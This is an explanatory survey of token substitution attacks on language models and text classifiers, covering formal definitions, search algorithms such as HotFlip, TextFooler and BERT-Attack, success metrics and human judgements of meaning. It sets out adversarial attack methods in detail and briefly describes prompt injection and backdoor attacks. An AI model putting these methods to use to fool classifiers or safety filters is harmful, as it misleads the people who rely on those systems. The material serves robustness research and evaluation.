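# Token substitution attacks on language models and the misleading outputs they cause

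## What a token substitution attack is

A token substitution attack changes a few words or word pieces in a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer about it, although a person would give the same answer for both versions. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a model trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The model changed its classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films".

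Such inputs are a type of adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against simple spam filters in 2004 and against image-recognising neural networks in 2013. In an image, an attacker can spread a change so thinly over thousands of pixels that nobody sees it. An attacker can't do this with text, and much of the subject's difficulty follows from that.

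### From text to answer

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words, each with its own number, and a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into them. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for preferring pieces to whole words. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not mark words with spaces, so it is unclear what the words are. Second, the number of distinct words in a text grows somewhat faster than the square root of its length, so any fixed list of words will eventually be incomplete. Pieces can be recombined to cover new words.

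Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. To split a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the learned joins in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens.

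Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) write the remaining steps as three equations in *Confidence Elicitation*. A tokenizer t turns the text x into token numbers, Z = t(x). The model looks up each number in a table E to get an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, so that X = E(Z). It then computes a prediction from the embeddings, ŷ = f(X). The token numbers are arbitrary, so those for "use" and "utilize" have no more in common than any other two. The model learns any similarity between the words during training.

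A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. A generative model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the answer and repeats the process. It can also serve as a classifier, either by writing out the label or, on a multiple-choice question, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the offered answers. In every case, continuous scores determine a discrete choice. If "unfavourable" has a probability of 51% and "favourable" 49%, a slight change in those probabilities is enough to reverse the answer, and one different token early in a generated answer can change the rest of it.

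### The formal definition

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, state the attack with the help of a labelling oracle O, an imaginary judge who always returns the true label. Let f be the model, x an input that it gets right, y the correct output, and S the set of altered texts that the attacker may use. An altered text x′ succeeds if three things hold:

1. x′ is in S.
2. f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model's output has changed.
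3. O(x′) = O(x), so the correct output has not.

Since f(x) was right to begin with, the model now errs on x′ while y remains the right output.

The attacker builds the allowed set S from a candidate set of replacements for each token t, which Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) write as S(t) in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field. Combining the choices at every position gives the altered texts. A sentence of 20 words with five options per word, including the original, has about 95 trillion versions. That is too many to run a model on, so an attack needs a way to search them. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper behind a widely used software library, divides every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) folds the constraints into the allowed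 set, so S contains only the texts that the transformation can reach and the constraints permit.

The goal can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). When a model generates text, more kinds of wrong output are possible. Roth and colleagues describe an English-to-German translation system that correctly translated "Save me it's over 100°F". After an attacker changed the figure to 102°F, the German version gave the temperature as 22°C. Strictly, this breaks the third condition, because a correct translation of the new sentence would contain 102 and not 100. Chen and colleagues also give a looser criterion that covers this case, which is that the model's output on x′ differs from a person's interpretation of x′, or f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

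### Why "y remains right" is the hardest condition to check

A computer can check the first two conditions by looking up the candidate sets and running the model. It can't check the third directly because that requires the oracle, which doesn't exist. Researchers on images avoid this problem by keeping the change too small to notice, but Morris and colleagues point out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. In practice, most attacks on text use sameness of meaning as a proxy for sameness of label, and an automatic score as a proxy for sameness of meaning, though either proxy can fail.

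A substitution that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would change the correct label. A substitution can also change the meaning without changing the label. Chen and colleagues consider a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the claim that we should have some outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" changes the sentence's meaning, but the second half still supports the claim, so the label stays the same.

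Substitutes chosen automatically can change a sentence's meaning. A thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind" becoming "the whole competition of human kind". Other attacks choose words with nearby embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so Roth and colleagues note that the candidates can include antonyms, such as "fast" and "slow", unless the embeddings have been adjusted to separate them. *Adversarial Lens* (2025) describes an attack that takes replacements from the model's own attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and acknowledges that minor changes of meaning are likely.

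Many attacks add a second model that scores how similar the whole texts are, and reject x′ if the score falls below a threshold. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that if this score is too high, the attack can count a text whose meaning has changed as a success. The flaw it has found is then in the similarity model rather than in the model under attack. Studies disagree on how often this happens. Chen and colleagues cite human evaluations in which meaning and label were mostly preserved, while the judges in Morris and colleagues' study rated the texts much less favorably.

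### Three kinds of replacement

The most common kind of token substitution attack replaces a word with a near-synonym. For example, Formento and colleagues change "use" to "utilize". All the doubts about the third condition apply to this kind of attack.

Another kind swaps a detail that should not matter to the task, such as one person's name for another. Changing Maria to Ahmed in a sum about apples changes the meaning but not the answer, so the test designer does not need a judge to decide whether the two words are synonyms. The designer does need to check that the detail is irrelevant, because a name matters if the question is who owns the apples. Code also contains such details. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a programming task in two versions, one with a function called removeLowercase and one with remove_lowercase. The change should not affect the program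 the model writes, yet the model failed on the altered version.

One kind of attack leaves the text unchanged and changes only the tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with the word "revolution" and a toy vocabulary that contains its single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. The tokenizer returns the whole word as one token, which is called the canonical split. The word can also be split into "re", "v", "ol", "ution" or into ten separate letters, and the toy vocabulary allows nine splits in all. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. The third condition certainly holds for this kind of attack, because the text is the same. Whether the model errs is a separate question, and Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics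 and Behavior*, confirm that byte-identical prompts can produce different behaviour. Because the tokenizer always returns the canonical split, an attacker can't deliver a different one by typing text into a chat window and has to give the model token numbers directly.

Words and tokens do not line up neatly in the research literature either. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, separate three operations that other work often lumps together:

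- Token substitution draws a replacement from the model's vocabulary and keeps the number of tokens fixed.
- Word substitution replaces whatever stands between two spaces, and may change the number of tokens.
- Synonym substitution takes the new word from WordNet, a lexical database, and may also change the number of tokens.

In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues picked the replacement tokens at random. These changes are noise rather than an attack, because an attacker chooses the replacements. When the researchers compared chosen and random replacements at the same positions, the chosen ones disrupted the output more in all six models they tried.

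### Neighbouring attacks

A token substitution attack replaces some tokens in the input and leaves the rest unchanged. A suffix attack keeps the original text whole and adds tokens after it, which can be gibberish because they don't have to match any original wording. Prompt injection exploits applications that join untrusted text, such as a web page, to instructions from a more trusted party. The page contains its own instruction, and the model follows it. A person reading the page would see that instruction, but would find nothing wrong with text altered by a good substitution.

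In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the model's training so that a chosen pattern, called the trigger, later causes a chosen behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues observe that this requires control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A token substitution attack exploits errors left by ordinary training, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training. Researchers also use similar searches to make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

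### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its gradients, which indicate how a small change to a given embedding would increase the error. With grey-box access, the attacker sees only the output probabilities, but can still use them to judge each swap. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct label from 95% to 70%, it is worth keeping. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the final output and has no sign of progress until the label changes.

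Text is hard to attack even with full access to the model. Following a gradient through the continuous embedding space usually leads to a point that matches no token. Formento and colleagues note that moving from there to an actual token tends to produce unnatural text that loses its original meaning.

Papers define these terms differently. Formento and colleagues use roughly the definitions above, but also count access to input embeddings as grey-box. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks that use the model's confidence scores as black-box, and reserves "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore describe attackers with very different information. For text, Formento and colleagues' division seems more useful, because losing access to probabilities changes what a search can do. They also regard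 answer-only access as the realistic case for commercial models, whose interfaces return only generated text. Their attack recovers some of the missing information by asking the model how confident it is. White-box tests are still useful as a worst case, even where no real attacker would have such access.

### How researchers measure success

Three percentages recur in results on these attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally got right that it gets wrong after the attack.

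Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gets 900 right. Its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack leaves the 100 errors alone and works on the 900. Afterwards 720 are still right. Accuracy under attack is 720/1,000, or 72%, and attack success rate is 180/900, or 20%. The figures hang together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, which here is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A model with a clean accuracy of 75% and an attack success rate of 4% would also end at 72%, though it is much less accurate on clean text and much harder to attack. Describing a result therefore takes two of the three numbers, which are clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack.

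Real figures can be far more lopsided. TextAttack's documentation gives an example in which misspellings were used to attack an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that classified film reviews. The model classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly before the attack (78.5% clean accuracy) and 29 after it (14.5% accuracy under attack), for an attack success rate of 81.5%. The attack changed an average of 15.5% of the words, or about three in a typical 19-word review, and queried the model about 33 times per review.

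Accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the model. The 720 texts in the worked example survived one search, but a better search might break some of them, so 720 is an upper limit on how many texts are safe from every change in the allowed set. A certificate is a proof that no substitution within a stated set can change the model's output for a given input. It does not cover synonyms outside that set.

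Other measures describe the altered text. Semantic equivalence means that two texts have the same meaning, and there are three ways to test it:

- People can rate it. Morris and colleagues propose asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4.
- A similarity score can stand in for them, usually the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that represent the texts.
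- Another language model can act as judge.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a reference language model. High perplexity usually means the text is unnatural, and many attackers therefore set a maximum for it.

Negative log-likelihood measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens of a text on average, and perplexity is its exponential. Higher values of either mean worse prediction. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a negative log-likelihood of 3.9 on clean text, or a perplexity of about 50. Replacing 30% of the words with synonyms raised the negative log-likelihood to 5.4 (a perplexity near 230), and replacing 30% of them with random words raised it to 7.4. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random tokens raised it to 8.6 (a perplexity of more than 5,000). Yet random words and random tokens changed the text that GPT-2 went on to generate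 by almost the same amount, 0.57 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a ranking of substitutions by one measure may not hold for another.

### Errors in both directions

A successful substitution attack, as defined above, exposes over-sensitivity, where the output changes although the meaning has not. Models also show the opposite fault, under-sensitivity, where the meaning changes but the output does not. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, built tests for both, called "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) later searched for changes to reading-comprehension questions that made a model's original answer wrong but led the model to give it with even higher probability. For under-sensitivity, the second and third conditions of the formal definition are reversed, so that f(x′) = f(x)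 while O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Chen and colleagues show both faults in one model, a version of BERT (a language model from 2018) trained to recognise duplicate questions. It compared two questions about how analog and digital systems differ and labelled them duplicates with 92.2% confidence. One altered word in the first question was enough for each fault:

- Over-sensitivity: "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" became "What's the difference between analog and digitized system?" The model switched to "not duplicates", with 92.3% confidence.
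- Under-sensitivity: "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" became "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" The model still answered "duplicates", and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

A low attack success rate on synonyms is not good news by itself, because a model that ignored its input altogether would never be over-sensitive. Larger models have shown under-sensitivity too. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports tests with elementary school problems, slightly reworded so that the familiar answer no longer applied. Performance often fell by more than half. Mistral-Large-2 scored 62.4 on the original problems and 18.1 on the altered ones. The models may have taken the changes for typing errors and answered the question they thought the user meant. The researchers tried a prompt stating that the problems were correct as written and should be read strictly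 literally. It raised Mistral-Large-2's score on the altered problems only to 23.4 and lowered its score on the originals to 55.7.

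## Automated searches for misleading substitutions in text classifiers

Most of the standard programs for finding misleading substitutions date from 2018 to 2021. Researchers used them to attack classifiers of film reviews, news stories and sentence pairs. The models were tiny by present standards. The version of BERT that most of these papers attacked has about 110 million parameters. The programs still matter because later attacks reuse their parts. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which describes a gradient attack on a classifier of Twitter posts, reviews BERT-Attack and similar programs as background.

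Studies of these searches often use the same few datasets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each, while IMDB contains whole film reviews, about 215 words each. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and AG News contains short news items on four topics. SNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and the model must decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

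### Why nobody tries every combination

According to *Searching for a Search Method*, a text of W words with T candidate replacements each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word text with 8 candidates per word has 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19. Checking them all at a million model queries a second would take about 385,000 years.

Limiting the number of changes makes an exhaustive search practical only for short texts. If at most three words in a 20-word text may change, there are about 596,000 possible versions, which a patient attacker could check. With the same limit, a 215-word review has about 840 million.

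Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always finds it. They also showed that a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable score if replacements have diminishing returns. This means that a replacement never adds more to the attack after other replacements than it would have added before them.

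The guarantee is limited because Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns only for two simplified classifiers. Even where it holds, reaching 63% of the best score may not be enough to change the label. If the best combination of substitutions would give the wrong label a probability of 75%, the search is guaranteed to reach only about 47%.

### The pipeline in four steps

Most attacks therefore examine a small part of the allowed set, and they do it in much the same way:

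1. Rank the positions by how strongly each word influences the model's output.
2. Generate candidate replacements for the word at the top of the ranking.
3. Filter out candidates that break the grammar or move the text too far from its original meaning.
4. Search by inserting the most damaging candidate and moving to the next position, until the label flips or the positions run out.

*TextAttack* divides these same operations into four parts and includes the ranking in the search method. Some attacks skip the ranking and pick positions at random.

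### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Scoring a swap exactly requires making it and running the model. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and each needs its own run. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how an attacker with white-box access can estimate the scores of all these swaps from one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

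Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token, e_b the embedding of its replacement, and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇J

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the current token's position and 0 everywhere else, so it becomes the difference between the gradient's entries for b and a. The two forms agree because the model only looks the embeddings up in a table.

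Take a made-up classifier with two labels and two-dimensional embeddings. The current word sits at (0.5, 0.4), the gradient there is (2, −1), and the loss is 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of 74% for the correct label. The attacker has two candidates:

- Word b sits at (0.7, 0.3). The step is (0.2, −0.1), and the estimated change is 0.2 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.5.
- Word c sits at (1.5, 0.4). The step is (1.0, 0), and the estimated change is 1.0 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0.

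The estimate favours c by a factor of four, but it may be wrong because a gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, and the loss may curve. Suppose the true change also contains a term of −2.2 times the square of the first coordinate of the step. The true change for b is then 0.5 − 0.088 = 0.412, which brings the loss to 0.712 and the probability of the correct label to 49%, so the label flips. The true change for c is 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, so an attacker who trusted the estimate and chose c would raise the probability of the correct label to 90%.

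Large steps are common in practice. Lei and colleagues point out that synonyms can lie far apart in embedding space. Roth and colleagues identify a second hidden assumption, that all the other tokens stay fixed, which fails when the attacker changes several words at once. They doubt that either assumption usually holds, but note that gradient searches tend to succeed anyway.

There is some direct evidence that relying on gradient estimates weakens an attack. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) compared a gradient estimate with exact scoring in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, drawing synonyms from WordNet in both cases. On IMDB, the gradient version cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, which reads text in short windows of words, from 86.6% to 37.4%. Exact scoring cut it to 10.0%, even though that search took the words in the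 order of the text. On one news classifier, the gradient version did worse than random synonyms. An attacker can avoid much of this loss by using the gradient to shortlist swaps and then running the model on those, a hybrid that Roth and colleagues also describe.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built the HotFlip attack mainly for a classifier that processed AG News articles one character at a time and labeled about 92% of unaltered texts correctly. The attack succeeded 98% of the time and changed about 4% of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

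For whole-word substitutions, the researchers required the two words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They also barred changes to stop words (common function words such as "the"). They found only 41 successful examples against a film-review classifier, or 2% of the texts it had classified correctly. In one, they replaced "good" with "terrific" in the remark that "enigma" is a good name for a deliberately obtuse film, and the classifier labeled the overall negative review as positive.

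Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) later tested the word-level version of HotFlip against BERT in *SemAttack*, using Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. The attack succeeded 71.5% of the time and changed 14.9% of the words. They describe HotFlip as allowing any word in the vocabulary as a replacement, so looser rules probably explain much of the increase from 2%.

Their own attack, SemAttack, also needs gradients, but it works in repeated steps rather than from a single estimate. Each step shifts the embeddings a little and then moves each one to the nearest word in its candidate set. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words.

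### TextFooler, step by step

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still learn a lot from its output probabilities. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack designed for this case. Later papers usually compared their methods against it.

TextFooler first scores each word by deleting only that word and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then sorts the words by score and drops stop words, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

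For the top-ranked word, the search collects up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, using embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart. It discards candidates with a different part of speech and puts each remaining one into the sentence. It then compares the new sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and discards candidates that fall below a set similarity.

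As described, this last check uses the original text for comparison, but the pseudocode uses the text as altered so far. With the pseudocode version, several small shifts of meaning could add up without any single one failing the check.

TextFooler chooses among the remaining candidates based on whether any of them flips the label. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and three candidates for the first word lower it to 85%, 70% and 60%. None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps the third, which lowers the probability most, and moves on to the second word. Two candidates for that word flip the label, with sentence similarities of 0.93 and 0.88. TextFooler picks the one with 0.93 and stops, even if the other would have lowered the correct label's probability further.

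One review in the MR movie review dataset reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed an LSTM's classification of this review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples per dataset. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed and 166 queries per text. The convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with only 3.5% of the words changed. The attack was least effective on a dataset of real and fake news articles, where BERT's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. The researchers found it easy to make a model call a real article fake and much harder to do the reverse.

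Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by picking positions at random and changing the same share of words. BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, compared with 11.5% when the positions were ranked. *Searching for a Search Method* seems to contradict this result. In its tests against BERT on MR, with candidates from a similar embedding space, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time when they ranked words by deletion and 17.6% when they used a random order.

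This is probably because the second experiment let both searches continue through the whole text. It also counted the changes on Yelp, where the random order altered 8.2% of the words and the ranked order altered 6.9%. A good ranking mainly reduces the number of words changed, and it raises the success rate when only a few changes are allowed.

### Other rankings, candidates and searches

Ren and colleagues compared the gradient baseline with an attack called probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which uses WordNet synonyms as candidate substitutes. For a named entity, such as a person or place, PWWS also considers the most frequent entity of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label.

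It also ranks differently. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, and calls that drop ΔP. It measures the word's saliency S separately, as the drop when an "unknown" symbol takes the word's place. The score for word i is

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.5 but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.1 and a synonym worth 0.20. The scores stand in the ratio 0.165 to 0.221, so the second word goes first. A ranking by saliency alone would have started with the first word, for which the attacker has no good replacement.

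PWWS worked very well on IMDB, where it cut a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by changing 3.4% of the words. It was much less effective on tasks with more labels. An LSTM that sorted Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics fell from 92.0% to 53.0% accuracy, with 35.1% of the words changed. Ren and colleagues give no query counts, but *Searching for a Search Method* reports that PWWS's word ranking took 71 queries per successful attack on MR with WordNet candidates, compared with 40 for ranking by deletion.

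*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes candidate replacements from BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words from their context. It ranks the words in a sentence by hiding each in turn, then gives BERT the complete sentence once and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates.

They leave the word visible at this second stage because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. For a word made of several tokens, they combine the candidates for each token and keep the combinations with the lowest perplexity. In sentiment tasks, they use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, which BERT does not distinguish from synonyms. They concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant.

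On Yelp, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, using 273 queries, while TextFooler cut it to 6.6% by changing 12.8% of the words, using 743 queries. TextFooler did better on SNLI when both attacks altered the second sentence, perhaps because that sentence's eight or so words give BERT little context.

The genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, is older than these and changes the search. Instead of improving one text, it keeps a population of 60 altered versions:

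1. It makes each version by picking a word at random, with a preference for words that have many neighbours. It takes up to eight neighbours in embedding space, keeps the four that a language model finds most fitting, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
2. It picks pairs of versions as parents, with better odds for those closer to the wrong label.
3. It builds a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, and then alters one more word.
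4. It repeats this for up to 20 generations and carries the best version over unchanged each time.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked only texts that the models had classified correctly. Their attack on an LSTM succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. On SNLI, they succeeded on 70% of pairs and changed 23% of the words. A greedy search with the same replacement routine succeeded on 52% of the IMDB reviews. The LSTM's accuracy on unmodified reviews was 90%, so a 97% success rate implies an accuracy of about 2.7% under attack.

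The price is time. Li and colleagues measured 2,582 seconds per IMDB review for the genetic attack, 42 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack.

| Attack | Model and dataset | Accuracy before → after (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 | Jin and colleagues |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 | Jin and colleagues |
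| TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | 89.4 → 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 | Jin and colleagues |
| PWWS | Convolutional network, IMDB | 86.6 → 5.5 | 3.8 | not given | Ren and colleagues |
| PWWS | Convolutional network, AG News | 90.6 → 56.7 | 16.8 | not given | Ren and colleagues |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, IMDB | 90.9 → 11.4 | 4.4 | 454 | Li and colleagues |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, AG News | 94.2 → 10.6 | 15.4 | 213 | Li and colleagues |
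| BERT-Attack | BERT, SNLI (second sentence) | 89.4 → 7.4 | 12.4 | 16 | Li and colleagues |
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | 90 → 2.7 (calculated) | 14.7 | not given | Alzantot and colleagues |
| Genetic | BERT, IMDB (50 reviews) | 90.9 → 45.7 | 4.9 | 6,493 | Li and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the attacks draw on different candidates and apply different filters, and an attack with looser filters has more texts to choose from. *Searching for a Search Method* criticises earlier papers for changing both the search and the set of allowed texts, then crediting the search for the results. When the set of allowed texts was held fixed, the genetic algorithm rarely performed well enough to justify the resources it used. Beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts at each step instead of one, had a success rate at least as high as the genetic algorithm's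 in 14 of 15 comparisons, usually with fewer queries.

### Working back from a wrong answer

All of these attacks use gradients or probabilities to rank substitutions, so they can't rank them when the model returns only a label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that works with labels alone. It starts with an altered text that already fools the model, then revises it to be closer to the original while still fooling the model.

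One attack swaps words for random synonyms until the label flips or 30% of the text has changed. If the label flips, the attack has succeeded, though clumsily, and every later query is useful because it shows whether the label is still wrong. The attack then puts each original word back on its own to test whether the label stays wrong. It applies the restorations that pass this test, starting with those that make the text most similar to the original, and stops when one more would bring back the correct label.

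A genetic search then improves the remaining substitutions. Alzantot's version favours texts that bring the model closer to the wrong label, but here the model already mislabels every text, so the search favours similarity to the original instead. It tries to restore more of the original words or find closer synonyms, and discards any version that the model classifies correctly.

In the tests on BERT and IMDB, the altered texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words after the random swaps. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search reduced it to 3.1%. The similarity score rose from 0.60 to 0.80 and then to 0.89.

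The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.0% to 1.1%, and on AG News from 94.2% to 5.8% with 12.2% of the words changed. Both results beat TextFooler's, even though TextFooler uses the classifier's output probabilities. This is less surprising given that TextFooler rejects any candidate below its similarity thresholds, while Maheshwary and colleagues maximize similarity but describe no minimum. Their published examples include "computer" replaced by "machinery" and "ski resorts" by "skating resorts".

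They report no query counts either. A search that runs all 100 rounds creates 29 new texts per round and checks each one with the model, so it needs at least 2,900 queries, not counting trials of individual synonyms. This attack would be expensive against a service that charges for queries and hard to run against one that limits them.

### What a success and a failure prove

A successful search proves that at least one allowed substitution changes the model's output, and anyone can check the result by giving the same text to the same model. Whether the new output is an error depends on the filters used to select replacements, and people have since judged that many of the replacements were not synonyms.

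The filters also have a large effect on the success rate. *Searching for a Search Method* ran the same greedy search on the same BERT model and MR reviews with three sets of candidates and filters. The search succeeded 20.6% of the time with neighbours in embedding space, 59.4% with WordNet, and 78.6% with HowNet, a database that matches words by their basic units of meaning. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a success rate unless they also know which filters were used.

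A failed search does not rule out misleading substitutions among those it didn't try. With the HowNet candidates, changing words in random order fooled BERT on 48.8% of the reviews. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of altered texts towards the best versions found so far, fooled it on 82.4%. The random-order search therefore missed a working substitution for at least a third of the reviews. Particle swarm optimisation used 2,039 queries per success, compared with 49 for random order, and it may also have missed some. Ruling out every misleading substitution would require checking the whole allowed set or having a certificate that covers it.

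## Human judgements of whether the meaning survives

People reject many of the altered texts that pass an attack's own filters. How many they reject depends partly on what researchers ask them, and in the early studies researchers asked an easy question.

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they had judges compare 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI pairs with the originals. The judges called each one similar, dissimilar or ambiguous. Counting "similar" as 1 and "ambiguous" as 0.5, the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs. Judges also labelled a shuffled mix of originals and altered texts, and the labels of the two versions matched for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs.

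Morris and colleagues thought the word "similar" was the problem. Two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even if they mean different things, as when "summer" is replaced with "winter". They showed judges both versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate the claim "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each of 100 successful examples.

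TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well short of the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer, so the average scores are a better guide to an attack as a whole than to any single text.

Morris and colleagues also ran the texts through LanguageTool, a grammar checker, and found that 38% of the perturbations introduced errors (50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack). Many were errors that people hardly ever make. For example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". The number of plurals after "a" rose from 20 to 294 across 3,115 texts. When judges were asked whether a short film review was real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

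### What stricter filters leave

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They used human ratings to choose higher minimum similarities, 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole texts, and rejected any text in which LanguageTool found new errors. The meaning ratings rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on the three datasets that people judged. The success rate against BERT fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of the five datasets they attacked, from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%.

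The word-similarity filter caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar check changed the rate by less than two points.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that Morris and colleagues set their thresholds where people agree on average, which excludes acceptable swaps that score lower. Because the strict filters reject some valid attacks along with the invalid ones, the results don't show that BERT is safe from all but 5% to 15% of valid attacks.

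Hauser and colleagues also confirmed that TextFooler's sentence check, as its pseudocode shows, does not compare each new text with the original. When they corrected this and left the thresholds alone, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp, so much of the attack's reputation seems to rest on this flaw.

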